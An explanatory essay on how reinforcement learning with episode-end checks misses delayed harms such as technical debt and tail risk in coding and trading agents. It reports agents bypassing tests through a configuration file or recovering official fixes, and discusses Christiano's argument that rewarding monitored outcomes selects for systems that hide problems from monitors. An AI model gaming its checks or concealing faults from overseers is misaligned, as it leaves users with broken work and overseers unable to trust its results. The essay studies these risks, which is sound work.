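# Checks at the end of a task and consequences that appear later

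## What a check at the end of a task sees and what it misses

An AI agent is a language model that issues commands to a computer, reads the results, and continues until it finishes a task or runs out of time. Developers increasingly train and test agents with automatic checks that run once, when the work stops, such as whether the code passes its tests or the trading account shows a profit. Some effects of the work, called *delayed consequences*, only appear afterwards. Code that passed its tests may fail under heavier traffic or be hard to change, and a strategy that earned money every month may lose all of it in one bad week. Training on a check that runs before these consequences appear may put no pressure on an agent to avoid them.

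### One task from request to score

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a task built around FastAPI, a Python framework for web services. The 18th of the request's 20 requirements was a piece of middleware (code that sits between incoming requests and the application) with two methods, one to read its statistics and one to reset them. The agent, which ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 Code, built nearly the whole feature, but it defined the two functions at the level of the file instead of on the middleware object. It passed 121 of the 137 hidden tests of the new behaviour and failed the other 16, which called the methods on the middleware object. After further training, the same model put the methods in the right place and passed all 137.

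Training a model works in much the same way as testing one, but on a far larger scale. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine at Amazon. Each task consists of a written issue, a repository frozen at one commit, a disk image with the necessary software, and a set of tests. The agent runs commands and edits files in a sandbox, an isolated environment created from that image. When it stops, the training program extracts the patch (the lines the agent changed), applies it in a separate grading sandbox and runs the tests there. The result goes to the learner as a number, and the program releases both sandboxes. In two weeks, Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs. The procedure does not include deploying the patch or having another developer build on it.

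One such attempt, from the first command to the score, is an *episode*, and the score is the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks its next action. For a language model, the policy is the model with its current weights. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts those weights so that actions leading to high reward become more likely. A *verifier* is an automatic procedure that turns the result into a score. When a verifier supplies the reward, the method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The main alternative trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer and uses its predictions as the reward. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, reserve this approach for the last stage of training, where they want better open-ended replies and no exact check exists.

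An *episode-end check* is a verifier that checks only the state at the end of an episode. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a very small example, a function that writes the candidate code and the tests into a temporary directory, runs the tests with a default limit of three seconds, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The directory is deleted when the function returns.

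A budget often determines when a task ends. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), a training and test environment for machine-learning engineering, an episode stops when the agent declares itself finished, replies without issuing a command, issues too many malformed commands, or runs out of turns, text or clock time. The same scoring procedure then runs on whatever the container holds. None of these stopping conditions depends on how long the code would be in use.

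How the score changes the model matters for everything that follows. Mehta and colleagues sample eight attempts at each task and compute an advantage for each one:

*A* = (*R* − *m*) / *s*

Here *R* is the reward of the attempt, *m* is the mean reward of the eight, and *s* is their standard deviation. Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. If eight patches all pass every test, then, the update cannot favour one that would have kept working for years over one that would have failed within a week. The *reward horizon* is the last moment whose events can still affect the reward, and here it falls when the tests finish running.

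### How developers build a coding verifier

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes test-based rewards in unusual detail. The team's pipeline starts from a pull request that human developers proposed and merged on GitHub, linked to the issue it resolved. The pipeline splits the change into a fix patch and a test patch, restores the repository to its state before the fix, and builds a container with a script that reports pass or fail. The script must fail when only the test patch is applied, because the bug is still there, and pass when both patches are applied. If either trial goes wrong, another agent repairs the verifier and the pipeline tries again.

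This procedure shows that the tests can distinguish the repository before the human fix from the repository after it. The agent's patch creates a third version, and the two trials provide little evidence of how well the tests will evaluate it. The tests also come from the same pull request as the fix, so they cover what the developers thought worth checking when they merged it.

Getting a reliable verdict from tests takes care. Before training, Yan and colleagues confirm that each task's reference patch passes and that an empty patch fails. They excluded two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real GitHub issues, because the empty patch passed. When they ran 500 reference patches under different execution conditions, 15 got different verdicts, 11 of them when the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic, so the same code can earn a different reward on a differently configured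 machine. The Qwen team found tests that checked something unrelated to the written task, and tests that passed only if the output repeated a typo from the original code.

These tests check only the final state of the repository. The Qwen team notes that a patch that fixes the root cause of a bug and one that only suppresses its symptom can both pass the same tests, so a pass-or-fail reward cannot distinguish them. The difference often matters only later, when the unfixed cause produces a new symptom somewhere else.

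Mehta and colleagues use a more elaborate rule than pass or fail. Their repository tasks come with two groups of tests. *Fail-to-pass tests* cover the requested behaviour: they fail on the original code and should pass after the change. *Pass-to-pass tests* cover existing behaviour: they pass on the original code and should go on passing. The reward is

*R* = *G* × (requested checks passed / requested checks in total)

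where *G* is 1 if every pass-to-pass test passes and 0 if even one fails. An agent that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25. An agent that satisfies all 12 but breaks 1 of 100 pass-to-pass tests scores 0. By this rule the FastAPI attempt above would have earned 121/137, or about 0.88, provided it broke nothing that already worked.

Partial credit helps the model learn from hard tasks. If each of eight attempts has a 10% chance of passing everything, a pass-or-fail reward gives them all the same score 43% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this sort of training, uses a pass-or-fail reward, 1 if the suite passes and 0 if it does not, and calls it a cliff. The gate *G* prevents an agent from earning partial credit for adding new features while breaking old ones.

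The gate protects the software's future users more than anything else in these rewards does, but only for behaviour that somebody has already written a test for. The 100 tests don't cover what the next developer will need from the code, unless the task's author happened to guess it.

### Three ways a consequence can come late

When code is scored, it may already contain a fault that none of the tests reveal. Suppose an agent writes a web service that opens a new database connection for every visitor and never closes it. Ten test requests succeed, but ten thousand visitors use up the connections and the service stops. A better test could catch this fault during scoring by sending ten thousand requests inside the sandbox. Verifiers can already measure more than whether output is correct. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark that gives an agent a series of tasks on one growing codebase, awards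 the point for an optimisation step only if the results are correct and the speed-up exceeds a set threshold.

The obstacle to more thorough checks at the end of a task is mostly the computation they require. In the training runs that Yan and colleagues traced, test execution accounted for 8–11% of the learner's step time with one test suite and 38% with two. Chang and colleagues stopped their coding-agent stage when the available computing power ran out, while the model was still improving, partly because each reward required starting a sandbox and running a test suite. A load test would add to that computation, and its result would depend on the processor and memory of the machine it ran on.

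Other consequences depend on something that has not happened yet. An agent asked to add prices in euros to a shop's software might write the euro sign and the tax rate directly into nine different files. Every test passes, and the shop works. Six months later the owner asks for a second currency, and a change that could have touched one file now touches nine. This extra work on later changes is *technical debt*. A stricter test of today's behaviour does not reveal it, because today's behaviour is right. A later request can reveal it, and a tester can write one in advance. *Multi-step SWE* comes close to this. Each step starts from the code the agent left behind, which makes it an *own-history evaluation*, and most of its verifiers also re-test behaviour from earlier steps. But the tester has to pick the requests, and an agent whose code handles those may still have made others harder. Controlled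 tests of maintenance examine how agents do on such sequences.

For tasks taken from GitHub, the later requests often already exist in the commits that followed the fix. The Qwen team deletes those commits from the agent's copy of the repository, since they may give away the answer. A grader could still keep them in a separate place and try applying them on top of the agent's patch, although a commit written to fit the human solution may not fit a different one that is just as good.

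A check at the end of a task can also miss *tail risk*, a small chance of a very large loss. A trading agent that sells insurance against a market crash collects a premium every month. If the episode covers a calm year, the account ends higher than it began and the agent gets full marks. The check misses the risk because no crash happened during the episode, not because a bug appears only under heavier load or a later request is needed to expose the problem. A tester can learn something by replaying a past crash or simulating a new one, but the score then depends on the tester's guess about how deep crashes are and how often they come. Strategies that profit from tail risk need separate treatment.

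Some real cases fit more than one category. A sudden surge of visitors, for example, is a random event that exposes an existing fault. The categories are still useful because their remedies differ. A fault that the check did not trigger requires a more thorough test now, a problem that makes later changes harder requires a longer evaluation, and a rare loss requires an assumption about how likely it is.

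### Honest passes and tampering

In all of these examples the agent really did what the check required, either by writing code that had the tested behaviour or by making a profit. Tampering with the check is a different problem, usually called reward hacking, and has a much larger literature. Yan and colleagues mention an agent that used a configuration file to bypass the tests. *One to More, More to One* (2026), on training software-engineering agents, distinguishes two forms of cheating: changing or bypassing the tests so that a wrong solution gets rewarded, and recovering the official fix from the repository's later history or from an outside source.

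The Qwen team makes a similar distinction. It counts any incorrect solution that passes as a false positive. Some false positives arise passively because the tests cover too little, while in reward hacking the agent actively exploits a leak. Writing code narrowly around the visible tests falls between the two, and the team lists it as suspicious behaviour.

Defences against tampering do not help when a check stops too early. *One to More, More to One* replays each patch in a fresh sandbox, so that altered tests or leftover processes cannot influence the score. The Qwen team also added a monitor that tracks the agent's commands, file accesses and network traffic during training and penalises suspicious shortcuts. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed with the help of such a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share of clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But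 the team counts any pass that did not set off the monitor as clean, which would include the web service with the unclosed connections.

### Why training concentrates on checkable work

Code is convenient for reinforcement learning because a computer can run it and report what happened. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and recommends running the code as the primary reward for most tasks where that is possible, with other signals supporting it. Chang and colleagues put the stages with hard, verifiable rewards early in their recipe because those rewards are the most difficult to game. Trading is convenient for a similar reason, since the account balance is already a number and nobody has to judge it.

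The method also works, at least by the measures it targets. In an experiment by Mehta and colleagues, one pass over 1,700 tasks raised Kimi K2.7 Code from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult repository problems, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. In *Train What You Deploy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call reinforcement learning with verifiable outcomes the dominant recipe for coding and terminal agents. According to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses a single service to run all the sandboxes for training and evaluation from model version V3.2 to V4.1.

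The convenience of checking at the end of a task is part of the reason these checks miss things. Masud and colleagues note that a program can meet its functional requirements and still be insecure, inefficient or hard to understand. Each of these flaws can cause problems for someone later. The Qwen team describes how researchers rewrite tasks to suit the verifiers they have, drop tasks that are hard to score automatically, or score only some aspects of the result. Consequences that take months to appear are especially hard to include, because the learner can't use an episode until it has been scored.

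## Theory: why reward that stops at the end of a task leaves later costs out

The full value of an agent's work includes what happens during the episode and what happens afterwards. If *T* is the moment when the episode ends,

full value = value up to *T* + value after *T*

Both terms are averages over possible outcomes, since the same work can turn out well or badly. A check at the end of an episode estimates only the value up to *T*, so the learner updates the model as if the value after *T* were always zero.

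As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent can do a task carefully or take a shortcut, and a pass is worth 1. The shortcut passes more often, but careful work is much less likely to cause a loss of 5 later.

| | Shortcut | Careful work |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing (average reward in training) | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Chance of a later cost of 5 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Average later cost | 2.00 | 0.25 |
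| Full value | −1.05 | 0.65 |

Training on the check makes the shortcut more likely, because the shortcut scores 0.95 and careful work scores 0.90. With a later cost of 5, the people who use the result lose 1.70 per task compared with careful work. The two methods have the same full value when the later cost is 1/7 of what a pass is worth. Above that, careful work is better, but training on the check still favours the shortcut.

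A gap of five percentage points would go unnoticed in one group of eight attempts, but the run by Mehta and colleagues covered 1,700 tasks with eight attempts each, or 13,600 attempts in total. If half of those attempts used the shortcut, the random error in the measured gap would be about half a percentage point, so a real gap of five points would stand out.

The size of the push is easy to work out for the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of each action in proportion to the reward that followed it. If *p* is the agent's probability of taking the shortcut, the push towards the shortcut is

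*p* × (1 − *p*) × (average reward of the shortcut − average reward of careful work)

With the episode-end check, the difference in the last bracket is 0.05. If the reward included the later consequences, the difference would be −1.70, a push 34 times as strong in the opposite direction.

### Equal credit for fragile and durable work

The group-based update from the previous section also ignores costs that appear after the task ends. Suppose six of eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about 0.58 and each failure gets about −1.73. If three of the passing patches close their database connections and the other three leave them open, all six still get 0.58, and training makes all six more likely.

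Now suppose that the grader could somehow account for later harm, and that it subtracted 5 from the reward of each of the three leaky patches. Their reward would be −4, and the advantages would be about 0.94 for the sound patches, −1.27 for the leaky ones and 0.50 for the two failures. The failures are now above average, which makes sense because patches that fail their tests never reach users, while leaky patches that pass do.

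Training on episode-end checks doesn't always make work less durable. If fragile and durable patches pass equally often, the reward favours neither, and the agent keeps whatever tendency it started with, apart from random drift and side effects of learning other things. Training pushes towards fragile work only when making work durable lowers the agent's score on the check. This can happen because durable work takes more turns. An agent that spends its last turns tidying its code may run out before it finishes the feature. Durability may also lower the pass rate directly, because a cleaner design often means changing more of the existing code, and under the rule that Mehta and colleagues use, breaking one existing test reduces the reward to zero.

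A developer would need only a small bonus to favor durable work if it already earns the same reward as less durable work. If durability lowers the pass rate, the bonus has to be large enough to offset the reward lost on failed checks.

### A true end and a time limit

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered a version of this problem with simulated robots long before anyone trained coding agents this way. A game of chess ends at checkmate because nothing more can happen, but a simulated robot that is still walking after 1,000 steps stops only because the programmer wanted to start a new episode. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue that a learner should treat these two kinds of ending differently.

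Their smallest example has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. B has no exit, and every step there gives a reward of −1. If the episode has a fixed length and the agent can tell how much time is left, the best policy is to stay in A until the final step and then jump. The agent collects 1, and the episode ends before it receives any negative reward. If the task continued indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each step's reward count 1% less than the one before it, the jump would be worth 1 − 99 = −98.

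The Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When Pardo and colleagues gave it 300 time steps and told it how many were left, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This gained some extra distance, and the fall would have come after the last step that counted. The robot did what it was rewarded for, moving as far forward as it could in the time it had, without tampering with anything.

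If the programmer actually wants a robot that keeps hopping, the remedy is to add an estimate of what would have come next:

value now = average of (reward up to *T* + γⁿ × *v*(*S*))

*S* is the state at the time limit, *v*(*S*) is the estimated value of carrying on from that state, *n* is the number of steps left until the time limit, and γ is the discount factor. Using a learned estimate in place of rewards that the learner hasn't observed is called *bootstrapping*. The learner adds the estimate at a time limit, but not at a true end such as a fall. Pardo and colleagues trained a Hopper this way on episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

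The learner treats the end of a coding episode as a true end, particularly when the agent declares itself finished. Because people will go on to run the code, for them it is a time limit. An obvious fix is to add a term *v*(*S*) for the value of the finished repository, but that value would be difficult to obtain.

The Hopper's estimate was based on data, because a robot in mid-hop at step 200 looks much like one at step 50, and training included thousands of examples of what follows step 50. Pardo and colleagues point out that bootstrapping only works if the predictions are reliable, and they recommend starting episodes from varied states so that the learner encounters enough of the task. A finished repository has no similar state earlier in the episode, and no training episode begins with submitted code and continues through a month of traffic or a year of changes. The training program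 scores the patch and releases the sandbox, so no later reward arrives from which to learn the estimate. Randomising the starting point doesn't help if every episode still stops at submission. The group-based method has no *v* to extend anyway, because it never estimates the value of states.

A developer could still estimate later costs with information from outside the episode. They could keep some sandboxes alive and put the code through later work, or train a predictor on the histories of real software projects. Either method would take more computation or data, and the predictor might be wrong about code that doesn't resemble its training examples.

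### How far training really reaches

Training can respond to events after an episode ends. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, defines the *incentivized episode* as the stretch of time after an action over which training directly penalises a model for failing to optimise. Its end is close to the reward horizon described in the previous section. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can be much shorter than six months but not longer, because no update could have depended on anything that happened after 1 July.

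What developers call an episode may not match the period over which consequences affect training. Carlsmith discusses a test in which an agent can take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent, with each day counting as one episode. Simple policy-gradient methods, the family to which the group-based update belongs, learn to take the point. With certain settings, Q-learning, another common method, gave the points away almost 90% of the time, even though its designers had set it to ignore later episodes. Developers therefore need to examine the algorithm, and preferably test it, before assuming that it ignores consequences after the episode ends.

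Selection between models can also reflect consequences that appear too late to affect the updates within a training run. For example, a company might release two coding models, find after a year that one writes code that keeps breaking, and drop that model's training recipe. Those failures would then have influenced which models exist. Carlsmith thinks this kind of selection will usually be much weaker than the training updates. It also produces only one judgement of a whole model after months of use, so it gives developers little information about which of the model's millions of actions to change.

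Another way to account for later costs is to reward an action for its predicted consequences. An expert reviewer might see nine copies of a tax rate in nine files and mark the patch down before anyone adds the second currency. Carlsmith notes that a perfect predictor would produce the same updates as waiting for the outcome. Real predictors are imperfect, and a model may learn to produce whatever the reviewer likes. RLHS and MONA both build on this idea. In RLHS, the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before judging. In MONA, an overseer rewards each step for its expected long-term effect, as David Lindner explains on the podcast AXRP (2025).

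### The same problem with human workers

Economists have studied a closely related problem for decades. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider an employee who divides effort between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In the simplest case, where an hour of work is equally tiring on any task, any bonus for measured work draws all of the employee's effort to it, because an hour of unmeasured work earns nothing extra. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may give up time spent on curiosity and creative thinking to drill what the test covers.

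They concluded, surprisingly at the time, that the best contract can be a flat wage if the employer needs both kinds of work and the employee would do a reasonable amount without a bonus. Under a flat wage, the employee earns the same however they divide their hours, so they have no financial reason not to divide them as the employer asks. Similarly, the indifferent reward described above doesn't push the agent to change its existing habits.

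The comparison is limited because people still work for a flat wage, whereas a model learns nothing from a flat reward, since every advantage is zero. The closest equivalent to a flat wage would be to skip this kind of training for tasks whose value lies mostly after *T* and rely on what the model has already learned. This would also give up the improvement in pass rates that the training was meant to produce.

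Scott Carrell and James West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, measured a case where better immediate results went with worse later ones. The US Air Force Academy randomly assigns students to professors in its required introductory courses. All students in a course follow the same syllabus and take the same exams, then go on to required advanced courses. The researchers could therefore compare professors without worrying that the best students had picked the best teachers.

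When a professor's students did better than expected in the introductory course, they tended to do worse than expected in the advanced ones. In calculus, less experienced professors did better than more experienced ones on the immediate measure but worse on the later one. Students' ratings of their professors were positively correlated with results in the current course, so they would not have revealed the problem. An academy that promoted professors on exam results alone would have tended to promote those whose students later did worse than expected.

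This is good evidence that an early score can rank people the wrong way round, because random assignment rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. But the study compared professors as they already taught, so it doesn't show what happens when someone starts rewarding the score. The data also couldn't establish why the pattern arose, although teaching to the exam is a plausible reason. The effects were modest, and calculus teaching is only one case. In other kinds of work, people who do well on the immediate measure may also do well on the later one.

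### Waiting longer before giving the reward

The direct response is to move *T* later. In a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman give one reason this is hard. If each step of a long task carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching a useful reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. At a 1% risk per step, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about 0.004% get through 1,000. Barak and Edelman therefore expect powerful systems to keep learning from short-term objectives.

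They think short-term training can still produce work that lasts. Their example is a bridge, which has to stand for decades, but engineers can test its stability before anyone builds it. The invented numbers from the start of this section support them to some extent. Suppose a developer adds a stress test that fails any patch in which it finds a hidden fault. If the test is equally good at catching faults from either way of working, and faults are as common in passing patches as in failing ones, it needs to catch only about 15% of them for careful work to have the higher pass rate, so even an imperfect test can reverse the direction of training. The hard part is knowing what to test. Engineers know what loads a bridge will carry, and a developer can often estimate a website's traffic, but nobody can list the features its owner will want in three years.

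Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), replied to the essay in a comment. He considers a business that uses an AI system to write its software. The business could judge the code by reading it and asking the system to explain its decisions, or it could run the code, monitor its use of resources and see what users report in the first hour. Christiano thinks that running the code is far more informative, and that this advantage grows as the system becomes more capable than its reviewers.

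But rewarding the system for what the monitors show also selects for systems that hide problems from the monitors. Suppose the business discovers some of this interference weeks later, labels those cases as bad and trains on them. The system may learn not to interfere with the monitors, or it may learn only to avoid interference that the business would discover within a few weeks. Both lessons fit the new training data equally well. Christiano compares the second to overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the general rule. He adds that it could give the system long-term goals, even though the business only wanted help with a short task.

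His argument is about tampering, but much of it carries over to honest work. If a company penalises every fault that users find within six months, its agent may learn to write code that lasts. Or it may learn to avoid only the faults that usually appear in that time, and keep hard-coding access keys that expire after a year. It could learn this without deceiving anyone or planning past the six months, because the penalty doesn't cover later faults. The penalty would still remove many faults that a check at submission misses, and some habits that prevent early faults, such as closing connections, also prevent later ones.

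A longer window may also make deliberate concealment more likely, but this is much less certain. *Scheming AIs* points out that training doesn't directly pressure a model to care about what happens after an episode, whether the episode lasts five minutes or a year. Carlsmith still says his intuition is that long episodes make goals beyond the episode at least somewhat more likely.

### Objections to Christiano's argument

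Edelman (benedelman on the forum) answered that Christiano's story requires businesses to ignore the danger it describes. He argued that hiding every trace of a problem is extremely difficult, and he expected some of the damage to become visible and alarm people. He also thought that companies would mostly pay for the damage themselves. He compared a badly behaved AI system to a dishonest employee or to shortcuts in engineering, problems that companies already spend money to prevent.

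Another commenter disagreed about who would bear the harm, arguing that much of it falls on society, as with carbon emissions, and that each business has a reason to remove the visible symptom without finding its cause. For delayed consequences in general, who bears the harm seems to depend on the case. A company that maintains its own software for ten years has to deal with its own technical debt, but a contractor who hands over the code and leaves does not, and neither does a developer who trains a model that other companies use.

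Christiano agreed that risky tampering would almost certainly hurt profits to some extent, and he thought a relatively easy technical fix would have a good chance of being adopted. But he worried that businesses already have an easy response, which is to train away each problem as it becomes common enough to matter. If nothing better is available, competition pushes them towards that response, which may teach the wrong lesson. He put the chance of a significant problem with tampering at about 40% if developers kept using roughly the same techniques, and called this a wild guess.

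Barak objected to the idea of a single system that does everything. He thought a company would give different AI systems the jobs of proposing, writing, testing and evaluating a feature, and judge each of them on a simple measure, such as how fast the website loads, that a human manager could check without understanding the code. Christiano agreed that work would probably be split up this way, but he compared it to outsiders supervising a team of senior engineers who care only about looking good today, not about how their decisions will look in hindsight. The engineers could criticise each other's proposals and suggest tests, but those tests would all still be short. He was fairly optimistic that this could work even with systems more capable than people, though far from certain.

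Barak's suggestion helps most with faults that one of the simple measures would detect, such as the unclosed connections. Nine copies of a tax rate would still go undetected unless somebody had already created a measure of how easy the code is to change later.

### Habits that training leaves alone

The decomposition at *T* shows which consequences the reward leaves out, but not how an agent will behave with respect to them, because the model already has habits from earlier training. Its training data included a great deal of code written by people who had to maintain it, along with their complaints about code that was hard to maintain. Christiano makes the related point in the same thread that models trained only to predict the next word still gain a reasonable understanding of how things develop over long periods. An agent may close its connections because most of the code it learned from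 does so, and a reward that is the same either way doesn't discourage this. Some training recipes also penalise the model for drifting far from its starting point, which would help to preserve such habits.

Good results at the check may also go together with good results later. Suppose the shortcut in the table passed only 85% of the time, because careless work tends to break things immediately as well. Training would then favour careful work even without any information about later costs. In general, training on the check raises the average later cost if the ways of working that pass more often have higher later costs, and lowers it if they have lower ones. Carrell and West found a case where better results on the first measure went with worse results on the later one. For coding agents, the direction of the relationship can't be worked out from theory, and it may differ between an unclosed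 connection and a design that is hard to extend.

The relationship between reward and code quality may also change during training. Early on, most failures come from plain mistakes, and an agent that makes fewer of them probably writes better code in every respect. Once nearly every attempt passes, the remaining differences in reward may come from factors such as whether the agent finishes within the budget, where extra care is a disadvantage.

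## Theory: strategies that profit until a rare loss

Theory gives a clearer answer for trading agents than for coding agents, because a trader can build a strategy that makes money in almost every test but only breaks even or loses money on average.

The simplest such strategy is to sell options. An *option* is a contract that pays its holder if a price crosses an agreed level by an agreed date. The seller receives a fee, called the premium, and owes nothing unless the price crosses that level. Selling options on unlikely events works like the crash insurance mentioned earlier. If the premium matches the odds, for example $100,000 for a 10% chance of owing $1 million, the seller breaks even on average but profits in nine years out of ten.

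### A fund that needs no skill

In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) imagine a hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment pool) whose manager, Oz, raises $100 million and promises to beat one-year government bonds, which pay 4%, by at least 10 percentage points. At the start of the year he sells *binary calls*, options that pay a fixed $1 million each if the stock index rises above a set threshold. He chooses a threshold that gives a 10% chance of a payout, so each call sells for $100,000.

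Oz wants enough money in hand to pay every call. If *c* is the number of calls, and amounts are in millions of dollars,

*c* = 100 + 0.1*c*

which gives about 111 calls. He puts the whole $111 million into government bonds.

There is a 90% chance that the index doesn't rise that far. Oz then owes nothing, and the fund holds about $115.5 million, a return of 15.5% in a year when bonds paid 4%. There is a 10% chance that he pays out $111 million and his investors keep only about $4.5 million of interest. The average outcome, weighted by probability, is about $104 million, which the investors could have had by buying the bonds themselves.

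Oz charges 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above 4%. After these fees, his investors' money grows by 11.2% in every year without a payout. The chance of five such years in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If that happens, $100 million grows to about $170 million and nobody ever discovers the risk. Foster and Young estimate Oz's expected fees over the five years at more than $19 million.

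### How to imitate any track record

Oz could have aimed for a different return. Let *x* be the fund's growth in a year divided by the growth of its benchmark, such as bonds or a stock index, so that *x* = 1.1 means the fund ended the year with 10% more than the benchmark would have produced. A manager with no skill cannot achieve an average *x* above 1. Foster and Young prove that such a manager can still produce any chosen series *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ over *t* years, provided none of the values is below 1, with probability

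1 / (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₜ)

The proof repeats Oz's trick every year. Suppose the fund starts a year with *w* dollars and the manager wants to beat the benchmark by the factor *x*. The manager sells *c* options, each of which pays $1 with probability 1 − 1/*x*. At a fair price they bring in *c*(1 − 1/*x*) dollars, and to have enough money to pay all of them the manager needs

*w* + *c*(1 − 1/*x*) = *c*

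The solution is *c* = *xw*, so the fund now holds *x* times what it started with. The manager invests all of it in the benchmark. With probability 1/*x*, the options expire worthless and the fund has beaten the benchmark by a factor of *x*. Otherwise, the buyers of the options take the money and the fund closes. Multiplying the yearly probabilities gives the formula.

The strategy creates no value, because a 1/*x* chance of having *x* times as much money is worth what the manager began with. In a later version of the paper, Foster and Young replace the fair price with one from a standard option-pricing model and show that the manager can do at least this well. In that model, stocks tend to grow faster than bonds, so an option that pays when stocks fall costs more than the true odds justify, and the seller keeps the difference.

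The chance of surviving without a crash depends on how far the manager tries to beat the benchmark, as Foster and Young calculate:

| Extra return per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

A manager who claims to beat the market by 3% a year will therefore usually have a clean ten-year record. Daily reports don't help, because the manager then needs only a tiny extra return each day, with a tiny chance of ruin, and the chance of surviving the whole period stays the same.

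The manager doesn't have to be dishonest. Foster and Young note that investors get the same outcome from a con artist as from someone who sincerely believes they can outsmart the market. Similarly, rewarding a trained agent for profit can make it sell options more often, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone and doesn't understand the risk.

### Eight good years on real prices

*Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) applies a similar strategy to actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. Its hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners, starts with $10 million and regularly sells *put options*, which pay the buyer if a price falls. These options last up to three months and pay out if the S&P 500 stock index drops by more than about 7%.

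The fund earned an average of 3.7% a month and lost money in 6 of 96 months, while the index earned 1.4% a month and lost money in 36. The fund's Sharpe ratio, the average return above the safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of returns, was 1.94, about twice the index's 0.98. Lo lists a total return of 2,721.3%, but his monthly figures show that this is the final value as a percentage of the starting value. The economics blog Econbrowser also reads it this way, saying that $100 million would have become $2.7 billion in the fund and $367 million in the index.

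The only visible warning came in 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt. The fund lost 18.3% in August and 16.2% in September. This *drawdown* (a fall from the account's highest value to a later low) was about 32%, while the index fell about 14%. The fund then gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November and finished the year up 87.3%. Checking the account only each December would have shown a profit in all eight years.

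Lo's simulation shows that a dangerous strategy can do well for eight years, but not how often real managers use one. Foster and Young cite research by Agarwal and Naik (2004), which found that many stock-focused hedge funds have returns resembling those of a put seller. Foster and Young add that this doesn't prove the managers followed such a strategy knowingly.

Selection can make records look even better. Hedge fund databases often drop funds that have closed, leaving only the survivors. Lo calculates that among 30 funds with no skill, the best will show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.04 on average. A developer who trains 30 trading agents and keeps the one with the best test record has the same problem.

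### Postponed bonuses, clawbacks and penalties

Oz collects fees every year, before anyone knows whether the fund will crash. Delaying the bonus would not stop a manager with no skill from expecting a large one. Foster and Young consider a manager who fakes an extra return of 10% a year on top of bonds paying 5%, and who receives the 20% bonus only after ten years. The fund has a 38.6% chance of surviving that long, in which case $100 million grows to $352 million. Foster and Young give the expected bonus as $43.3 million, but their formula calculates the bonus if the fund survives. Multiplying that by the chance of survival gives an expected bonus of about $16.7 million. The manager also collects the yearly 2% fee.

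Some contracts pay a bonus only when the fund exceeds its highest previous value. This condition has no effect on a manager who keeps the money in bonds and sells options, because the fund reaches a new high every year until it collapses. Requiring the manager to own part of the fund also has little effect. The manager's share breaks even on average, since the options sold at a fair price, and the fees on other investors' money are still profit. The manager could also offset the risk on that share with other trades.

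Penalties look more promising, but Foster and Young show that they have an awkward side effect. Suppose the manager must put down a deposit *D*, which they lose if the fund crashes, and earns a total fee *F* for beating the benchmark by the factor *P* over the whole period. A skilled manager could skip the fund, invest the deposit privately and gain *D*(*P* − 1). They will therefore run the fund only if

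*F* > *D*(*P* − 1)

An unskilled manager collects the fee with probability 1/*P* and loses the deposit otherwise, so the fund is worthwhile for them if

*F*/*P* > *D*(1 − 1/*P*)

Multiplying both sides by *P* turns this into the skilled manager's condition, so any deposit large enough to keep out the unskilled manager also keeps out the skilled one. This reasoning applies to an unskilled manager who cares only about average earnings. A risk-averse one might stay away, but could also spread the risk by running several funds with independent bets.

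The published version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), derives exact limits on how much of the skilled managers' fees unskilled managers can capture. The amount remains substantial when investors postpone payments, impose penalties or use *clawbacks*, which let them recover a bonus if later results are bad. According to the paper, no payment scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Until the crash, Oz's returns match those a skilled manager would have reported, so investors also need to know what the manager holds and how the strategy works.

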